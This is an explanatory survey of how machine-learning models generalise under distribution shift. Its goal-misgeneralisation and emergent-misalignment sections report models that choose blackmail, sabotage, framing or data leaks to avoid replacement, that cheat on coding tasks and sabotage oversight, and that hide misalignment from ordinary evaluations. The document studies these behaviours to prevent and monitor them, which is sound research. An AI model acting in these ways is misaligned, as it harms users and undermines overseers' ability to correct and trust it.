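- greater length, such as a command that takes 30 actions when no training command took more than 22
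- a new rule, such as a prompt stating that "twice" now means three times

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used a set of commands called SCAN to test whether the recurrent networks of the time could handle new combinations of familiar words and commands longer than any in training. When they split the commands at random into training and test sets, the networks got over 99% of the test commands right. When "jump" appeared only by itself in training, the best network got about 1% of the combinations with "jump" right. On the longer commands, the best result was about 20%.

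Lake and Baroni solved the "jump" problem in 2023 by changing how they trained a transformer. They gave it many small tasks, each with a few worked examples in the prompt, and changed the meanings of the words from task to task. The network could therefore succeed only by taking the meanings from the prompt and combining them. It then got over 99% of the "jump" combinations right but still failed every command in the length test.

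### Letter puzzles

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that this works only for problems close to the training data. They trained models from scratch to perform two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

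Two operations can form four ordered pairs. When models were trained on three of the pairs and tested on the fourth (the same operation twice), they wrote the correct steps every time but gave the correct answer in only 0.01% of cases. When models were trained on the two different operations in one order and tested on the reverse order, they got every answer right but every set of steps wrong. Both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN, so a model could reach the right answer by repeating the steps it knew.

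After training on four-letter strings, the models also couldn't handle strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make four. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, cite one explanation for such failures. A transformer handles longer inputs only if the method that works at every length takes up less of its capacity than a shortcut tied to particular positions, such as "put the first letter in fourth place", which works perfectly when every training string has four letters.

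Zhao and colleagues, like Ben-David and colleagues, prove an upper bound on the error after a shift. For test prompts that never occur in training, this bound exceeds the largest possible error, so the case for a "mirage" depends on the experiments.

Critics objected that tiny models on toy problems are a poor guide to large ones. Model size alone doesn't seem to explain the failures, because Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and in existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on the puzzles. A better objection is that the training data were narrow. Training on only two operations does little to make a model learn a general method for combining operations. Adding examples of the missing kind, about 15 in every 100,000, was enough for the models to learn it quickly, which suggests they already had most of the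 abilities they needed.

### How variety in the data affects what a model learns

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) varied the range of the training data. Each prompt contains a three-token example and the start of a second example. After "fig tin tin, oak cup" the answer is "cup", because the first example repeats its second token. After "fig tin fig, oak cup" the answer is "oak".

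In the most biased version of the training data, each token could play only one role. "Tin" might always be the second token of an example and never the first. A model could then learn that "tin" in third place means "repeat the second token", without comparing any tokens. At test time, Li and Webb reversed the roles, so these associations led to the wrong answer. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens did well on ordinary test prompts but failed on the reversed ones. Models trained with much larger vocabularies got both right.

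To check what the models had learned, Li and Webb recorded the average internal activity for each rule, then replaced one average with the other while a model processed a prompt. If the model represents the rule separately from the tokens, its answer should switch to the one the other rule gives. In models trained without the role bias, answers almost never switched with 50 or 100 tokens, but nearly always did with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, raising the number of rules from 2 to 10 increased the share of switched answers from 5% to 95%. A plausible reason is that memorising associations for thousands of tokens is harder than learning one rule. A plain network without attention also learned the rule, but needed about twice as many training steps, so in this task the data mattered more than the architecture.

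Variety has limits, too. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, analysed a very simple transformer that has to infer a linear rule, y = w·x, from examples in its prompt. Its prediction for a new input x has the form

xᵀ M c, where c = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ

The vector c comes from the n examples in the prompt and roughly equals the unknown coefficients w. The matrix M comes from training. If every training task used only the first or only the second feature, M keeps the first two entries of c and suppresses the rest. The model can then handle y = 3x₁ + 4x₂, although no training task combined the two features. Given examples of y = 3x₁ + 4x₃, it predicts roughly 3x₁, because M suppresses features that no training task used.

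### Distance from the training data

Voigt and colleagues measured how far test problems lay from the training data. They listed about seven million short arithmetic programs, such as sin(x) + x. A small transformer received 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write a program that reproduced them. The researchers trained it on programs from the inner 80% of the space of possible programs and tested it both there and in the outer 20%. They did this once with distances based on the programs' behaviour (the shape of the function's graph) and once with distances based on their structure:

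| Type of distance | Solved in the inner region | Solved in the outer region |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Structure | 18.8% | 13.0% |

The model produced unfamiliar behaviour from familiar structures as well as it produced familiar behaviour, but it lost almost a third of its accuracy on unfamiliar structures. Larger models did better in both cases, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures widened.

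Voigt and colleagues trained models on one mix of programs and tested them on another. On average, the problems the models solved were closer to a training example than the ones they failed. The researchers compare this to fuzzy retrieval, in which a model interpolates between training examples.

That interpretation is reasonable, but distance may matter partly because programs far from the rest are probably longer or more complicated, and a model trained in the outer region might find them hard too. The 13.0% may be too high, however, because the scoring accepts any program with the right outputs, including an equivalent one with a familiar structure. The models also had to write each program without intermediate steps, so the result may not apply to models that reason at length.

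### Supervised training against reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a pretrained language model further, in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. A common version, called GRPO, compares several answers to the same question:

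advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) popularised the claim that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. One of its tasks was a card game in which the player has to make 24 from four cards. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, so the solution for 2, 4, 6 and a king was 10 + 6 + 4 × 2. In the test, the prompt gave their values as 11, 12 and 13, so the same hand required 13 × 2 − 6 + 4. Another task was to follow directions through a city. The model trained with compass directions and was tested with "left" and "right".

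| Accuracy under the new rule | Starting model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation (per step) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Supervised training severely reduced performance, while reinforcement learning improved it slightly in the card game. Chu and colleagues also found that the model first needed some supervised training to make its output format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

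Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and investigated its cause by giving the trained models prompts with new rules but scoring the answers by the old ones. In most cases the models did about as well as in ordinary tests, so they could still play the game but were ignoring the new instructions. The rule had been the same in every training prompt, so the models could fit the training data without using it. When Lin and colleagues varied the rule during training, supervised models followed unseen rules much better. They also added worked solutions to prepare models for harder puzzles. With both changes, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning.

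Another part of the gap came from stopping training too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model had improved at mathematics but gained little elsewhere. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. Repetition itself seems to help. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. Smaller models gained less and tended to copy the length of the solutions but not useful habits such as checking a result. The training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, even as their reasoning improved.

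The two most recent comparisons seem to contradict each other. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) trained a small model on counting problems, either with GRPO or by fine-tuning it on its own correct answers. On new problems of the same kind, the model scored 67.3% before training, 77.8% after GRPO and 66.9% after fine-tuning. The comparison on longer problems was inconclusive because the GRPO models often reached the limit on answer length.

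In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies gave supervised training too little data. Reinforcement learning had used eight answers to each question, and supervised training only one. With one answer per question, their supervised models transferred less well from mathematics to other subjects. With about 138,000 answers, including wrong ones, the supervised models did as well as the one trained by reinforcement learning. Larger sets contained more of the rare solution methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on questions from other subjects.

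The best supervised model beat reinforcement learning, but 90% of the answers in its training mixture came from the model trained with reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues' worked solutions also came from a model trained that way. These results refute the claim that supervised training can only memorise, but they don't show that it would have generalised without reinforcement learning. Chaudhry's supervised model learned only from the untrained model's answers. When Chaudhry let it generate fresh answers over three rounds, it recovered about 30% of the gap.

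Output format may also explain part of the dispute. One of Hou and colleagues' supervised models scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, where guessing should give about 10%. Ignorance alone is unlikely to produce such a low score, so the scoring program probably couldn't read most of the model's answers. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports a similar case, in which supervised training on one task left a model worse than its untrained version across a wider set of tasks, largely because it produced gibberish. Reinforcement learning alone improved the model. A user would count gibberish as a failure, but it isn't evidence that the model had lost the ability to reason.

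Reinforcement learning plausibly leaves a model's other abilities more intact because the model trains on answers in its own style. It may also discourage copying. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) tested new combinations of known parts and found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to reproduce combinations that were frequent in training.

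### A disproof in geometry

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing the square until its short diagonal is also one unit long gives five. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where the o(1) shrinks towards zero as n increases. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number.

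Most mathematicians expected the conjecture to be true, and nobody had a disproof that the model could have copied, so the result rules out the claim that language models only return stored answers. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), the model was a general-purpose reasoning system that OpenAI hadn't designed for mathematics, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the field's leading journal without hesitation.

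The proof is weaker evidence that models can invent unfamiliar methods. It uses class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory, to build arrangements of points. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, who checked and simplified it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), trace its crucial ideas to earlier mathematicians, including Golod and Shafarevich. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". By the three tests, the proof is a new and extraordinarily difficult combination of known parts, which is also how human mathematicians often make progress.

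The range of the training data probably explains much of why language models can do this when the letter-puzzle models couldn't apply one operation twice. Published mathematics contains many examples of someone carrying a technique from one field into another, while the puzzles offered three pairs of operations. Long reasoning also lets a model try many approaches and discard the ones that fail. In Chaudhry's experiment, the untrained model was right 42.5% of the time on a single random attempt, but with 64 attempts it solved 98% of the problems at least once. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, so a model that rarely succeeds can still make a discovery if someone can recognise the correct attempt.

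*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second system, a team of AI agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that has since arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution. The agents worked on the problem for 15 rounds without internet access, carrying partial results and failed attempts forward. If the model's training data ended before May 2026, this suggests that more than one system could find the idea.

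To test whether a model can invent a method, researchers would have to remove that method from its training data. Golod and Shafarevich published their theorem on class field towers in 1964, so researchers could train a model only on earlier mathematics and see whether it produces something equivalent. That would be expensive, and there may be too little text from before 1964 to train a capable model. Removing one branch of number theory from a modern collection is more practical, but traces of it would remain in texts from other fields. A proof whose main idea experts couldn't trace to any earlier work would also be strong evidence.

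### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests novelty with small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the abilities the benchmark tests as exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. The score depends on how efficiently a player solves a game compared with people.

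People can solve all of the games in ARC-AGI-3, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 on games that are not fully public. Newer models have replaced both, so these scores don't establish a limit on what current models can do.

A model can do far better with suitable software around it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system that scored 100% on the public demonstration games in July 2026, at a cost of $2,986. Tycho can use a model to write a program that simulates the game, then test the program's predictions and plan with it. (Some systems for earlier ARC puzzles also trained the model on each new puzzle before it answered.) Tycho's developers could study the public games while they built it, so its score isn't comparable with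 the results on the less public set. A high score on games the developers had never seen would be much better evidence that such a system can work out unfamiliar rules.

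## Do trained goals and values carry over to new situations?

An agent (a program that chooses actions) can play an unfamiliar game skilfully and still pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish this from an ordinary loss of ability, which their slides illustrate with an agent that receives a picture with altered contrast. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent stays competent but works towards something other than what its training rewarded. That can be worse, because a skilful agent can do a lot of damage in pursuit of the wrong goal, while one that has lost its skills mostly causes accidents.

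### CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

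In training, reaching the end and reaching the coin had always earned the same reward, so the reward couldn't favour one goal over the other. The agents' inductive bias determined which goal they learned, just as inductive bias determines which feature a classifier uses when it learns a shortcut.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues trained an agent in the same way, and it got the moved coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels. A crude policy of always moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava plausibly explains the difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

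When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and more randomisation helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere in it.

Other games needed more variety. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, agents learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used a similar maze but chose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's own. This picks out levels where the cheese is elsewhere, because an agent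 that heads for the corner does badly there. The method produced the right goal when only 1% of the available levels were like this, but random sampling did not.

An agent's learned goal is easy to misjudge. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall in CoinRun permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. Its goal was closer to "move right" than to "reach the wall", yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. In a separate maze experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and they usually went to the gem. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, among over 1,000 agents trained on a simplified version of this task, the preference could change with the random seed alone.

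Observers can read a goal into almost any behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues also tried to measure goal-directedness in a small grid world. They calculated how probable a path would be if the agent were heading for some square, and how probable it would be under a policy with no goal. They found that a path to the target's old position was over 99.9% likely to be goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a randomly wandering path. The method requires a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

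### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a related problem in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, its answers included "Humans should be enslaved by AI", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

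The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original figure of 20% came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose for their interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. The amount of data also matters. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment.

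Betley and colleagues used two controls. In the first, models trained on secure answers to the same requests didn't become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to cause the effect. In the second, the training answers contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Those models didn't become broadly misaligned in the standard tests either. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request explains the code without implying that the assistant is malicious.

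The basic result also appears in later models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code made GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models less aligned.

### Villains in the training text

One explanation is that a language model learns many kinds of character from pretraining text, and fine-tuning can strengthen a bad one. Strengthening a character who gives bad answers makes the insecure code more probable, which lowers the training loss. The same character also gives bad answers to questions about money or health.

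Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested this with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. Of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they examined 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad data. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models removed most of the misalignment.

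Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer. Much of the harmful character was probably in the model already, because a score contains far less information than a written example. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of this character in four open models. They found features that raised misalignment to as much as 62% when strengthened. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

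*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's existing safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that started out better aligned deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60). But Wang and colleagues got similar levels of misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so lost safety training can't be the whole explanation. The two mechanisms could operate together. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards, a result that fits either account.

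### Inoculation prompting

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) developed a method much like the control with legitimate requests. They add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training and leave it out when the model is in use. In a toy example, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals.

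This could work because the instruction makes the training update smaller. When a model trains on an answer it assigns probability p, the update to that answer's score is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose a Spanish answer has a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it. The instruction then cuts 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.1, so training does much less to make the model speak Spanish in general.

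Tan and colleagues tested this idea by first teaching a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on such an association worked as inoculation only after this training. Wichers and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, found that prompts that bring out a trait more strongly also inoculate against it better.

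For the insecure code, Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced emergent misalignment, although the models still wrote insecure code. A more specific instruction, which told the model that its code often had a subtle error, also worked, but a closely matched version that didn't mention the error had no such effect. The method also worked on a dataset of odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. That dataset had caused some misalignment even though nothing in it was harmful, which is some evidence against the idea that models simply generalise from evil examples.

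The method has limits. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out harmful behaviour in the original model, perhaps because it refused. A more serious problem is that the misalignment may only be hidden. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested models with prompts that resembled their training data:

| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, standard prompt | Misaligned answers, prompt resembling training |
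|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |

The control with legitimate requests was therefore less clean than it had seemed, at least for GPT-4.1 (GPT-4o reached only 0.3% with the same prompt). After inoculation with the "evil assistant" instruction, even the harmless instruction "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers, though it had no such effect on the original model. An evaluation made up of ordinary questions can miss this misalignment because it doesn't cover the only part of the input distribution where the misalignment appears.

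### Teaching reasons as well as examples

If training examples fit several values equally well, a developer can try to tell the model which value they express. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on different documents about the intended values, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations, which expressed cheese preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to affordability, and the other's to a liking for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured pro-American positions on political questions.

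They then tried the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In the test, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has an opportunity to prevent this by, for example, leaking data. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, so the test was well outside the training distribution. Documents plus fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for a second. Fine-tuning on examples that included written reasoning cut the rates to 48% and 14%, respectively. With much more fine-tuning data, the second model did about as well without the documents.

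Li and colleagues compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the rules and one that split them into detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misalignment, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to justify harm. In one model, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, ran similar experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional scenarios:

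| Additional training | Approximate amount of text (tokens) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | 1% |

The last row is the best evidence of generalisation, because in those conversations the user has to make the difficult choice and the model only gives advice. That model also did best on a broader alignment assessment. It is less certain that the reasons caused the improvement, because Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's statement of principles, which could have improved the answers in other ways too. Without this step the rate was 19%.

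Developers differ in how much they rely on reasons. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Li and colleagues trace some of the differences between the Model Spec and Anthropic's principles for Claude to the difference between teaching a model clear rules and cultivating judgement it can apply in context. All the measurements above come from Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

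### Do these experiments resemble ordinary training?

CoinRun agents are tiny, and few developers would fine-tune a chatbot on thousands of examples of insecure code, so these experiments may not predict how deployed models behave. Schreiber and Goldstein make the strongest case that emergent misalignment is avoidable. They trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, and only two were consistently more misaligned after the insecure code. The misalignment also appeared late in training, and in five of the seven runs that produced it, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Wang and colleagues' more realistic experiments also support this view. A model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks showed no broad misalignment, though it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

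This is less reassuring for larger models, which were generally more susceptible. The two that were consistently affected had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, so results from small models may understate the risk for leading ones. Early stopping also doesn't always remove the problem. Under adversarial prompts, one of the two large models behaved much the same with or without it.

There is also evidence from commercial training. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found emergent misalignment in a production reinforcement learning setting and substantially reduced it with inoculation prompting. The Claude 4 models also chose blackmail in some fictional tests after ordinary safety training. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fact that the safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had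 no tools. When they added tool definitions to those conversations, harmful choices in the tests fell substantially, even though the tools were of no use for the users' requests.

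## How can a shift be noticed before it does harm?

Ordinary test questions did not reveal the misalignment in some of the inoculated models. No test before release covers every condition of use, so developers also monitor models after release. Some monitoring methods need only the new inputs, while others need the correct answers, which may arrive months later or never.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

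A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. For a single number, such as a patient's age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the age at which the share of younger patients differs most between the old data and the new. It then compares this gap with the gaps that chance would produce.

Testing an image one pixel at a time would miss changes in how the pixels combine. A developer can instead train a classifier to tell old data from new:

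1. Collect 2,000 old inputs and 2,000 new ones, and label them "old" and "new".
2. Train a classifier on half of each.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.

If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than chance, so its accuracy will be about 50%, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. An accuracy of 56% would be strong evidence of a shift. The classifier's probabilities also give the weights for importance weighting. If it gives an image an 80% probability of being new, images like it are about 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as common in the new data as in the old.

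A test can find a significant shift even when the model is as accurate as before. A classifier trained to tell the new hospital's scans from the old ones might reach 100% by recognising a logo that the new scanner prints in the corner, even if the logo has no effect on the diagnosis. With enough data, the test will also detect trivial differences. One remedy is to compare the model's outputs instead of the raw inputs, which ignores changes that don't affect its predictions. Stephan Rabanser and colleagues compared many tests for shift in 2019, and those that used a trained classifier's outputs did best overall.

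### Scoring a single input

To help a doctor decide whether to trust the model on the next X-ray, developers compute a score for each input and raise an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. A batch test can't support that decision because it evaluates many inputs together.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability a classifier assigns to the most likely class. The classifier's last layer gives each class c a number z_c, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by dividing exp(z_c) by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. A low maximum suggests that the prediction is uncertain.

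The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them:

E(x) = −ln Σ exp(z_c)

For example, a model might produce logits of 5 and 1 for one image and 2 and −2 for another. The top class has a probability of 98.2% in both cases, but the energies are −5.0 and −2.0. The second image produced weaker evidence for every class, and its higher energy marks it as less familiar.

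Other scores use the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features z lie from the average μ for the nearest class, relative to how much the features normally vary:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here Σ is the features' covariance matrix. A deviation of 5 counts as five standard deviations in a feature whose standard deviation is 1, but as only half a standard deviation in one whose standard deviation is 10. A nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to, say, the hundredth-closest training example, so it assumes nothing about the shape of each class's cluster.

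A single score can't show what kind of shift has occurred, which matters because a developer might discard corrupted images but collect labels for a new class. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that common scores separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones quite well, but gave heavily overlapping values to different kinds of unfamiliar image. They also proved that any single score has this problem. If many different inputs share a score, a shift can make some of them more common and others rarer without changing how often that score occurs. They therefore measure each input in several ways while an image generator removes noise from it step by step.

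### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) objects to any use of a classifier's probabilities or features to detect out-of-distribution inputs. The probabilities show how unsure the classifier is between the classes it was trained on, and the features show whether its representation of an input is typical. Neither measures how likely the input is to have come from a different distribution.

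Researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. Its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training task had not required features that separate dogs from cats. Uncertainty can also be high for familiar images. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a model is rightly uncertain which label to give, and uncertainty scores separated these photographs from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

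To test how well a model's features separate familiar from unfamiliar images, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on examples of both. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier had an error of over 5% on a difficult set of new classes. They call this error irreducible, although a non-linear classifier might reduce it. Existing detection scores did worse, largely because they also used irrelevant features. Choosing the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by over 10 points on average, but the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image were poor for others.

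Training can make a shift harder to detect. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) argues that a model trained on a single domain discards the features that identify the domain. When every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help the model diagnose a disease, but it would help the model reject a photograph of a cat. The paper proposes adding a check based on a pretrained model that has kept this information.

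Li and colleagues also tested outlier exposure, which trains a model to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images. It improved detection of most new classes, but lowered accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by over 10%. A good model should recognise a cat in a cartoon, and training it to doubt unfamiliar images makes that harder.

A separate objection is that a user needs to know whether an answer is wrong, and an unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In this invented example, a model labels 1,000 images:

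| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 855 | 45 |
| Unfamiliar images | 60 | 40 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would discard 60 right answers and let through 45 of the 85 wrong ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) concluded from experiments on popular datasets that very good detection of unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety. How well a monitor detected unfamiliar images also didn't show which monitor was best at catching errors.

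This objection partly defends the maximum probability, which is a flawed measure of unfamiliarity but remains the standard method for ranking answers by how likely they are to be right. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, note that detectors designed for unfamiliar inputs consistently do worse at this task. A model can use the maximum probability to abstain, passing a case to a person unless the score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold leaves fewer errors among the accepted answers but sends more cases to people.

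Distance in feature space can still add information to the maximum probability. Shin and Kim point out that the maximum probability compresses all of a network's features into one number, so it misses many small changes in them. They combined it with the distance to training examples of the predicted class, leaving out the main directions of variation because these mostly repeat what the probability already captures. The combination ranked answers at least as well as the maximum probability alone in 382 of 385 tests under shift. The gains were largest for weak models and natural shifts, but two versions of one transformer gained only 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points.

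Some of the apparent failures come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that counted one of the model's training classes as unfamiliar. Correcting this error raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. However, the paper presents its finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, and the finding doesn't resolve the dogs and cats example.

Safety-critical systems can use separate monitors for the two goals. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three monitors for a system that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. One checks that the flight is within the conditions the system was designed for, such as permitted weather. Another checks for images unlike the training data, and a third checks for signs that the model itself is failing. A foggy landing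 could trigger the first, while an ordinary-looking image that the model gets wrong might trigger only the third.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer often wants to know how accurate a model is on a whole batch of new data before anyone has labelled it. Average thresholded confidence, which Saurabh Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this in two steps:

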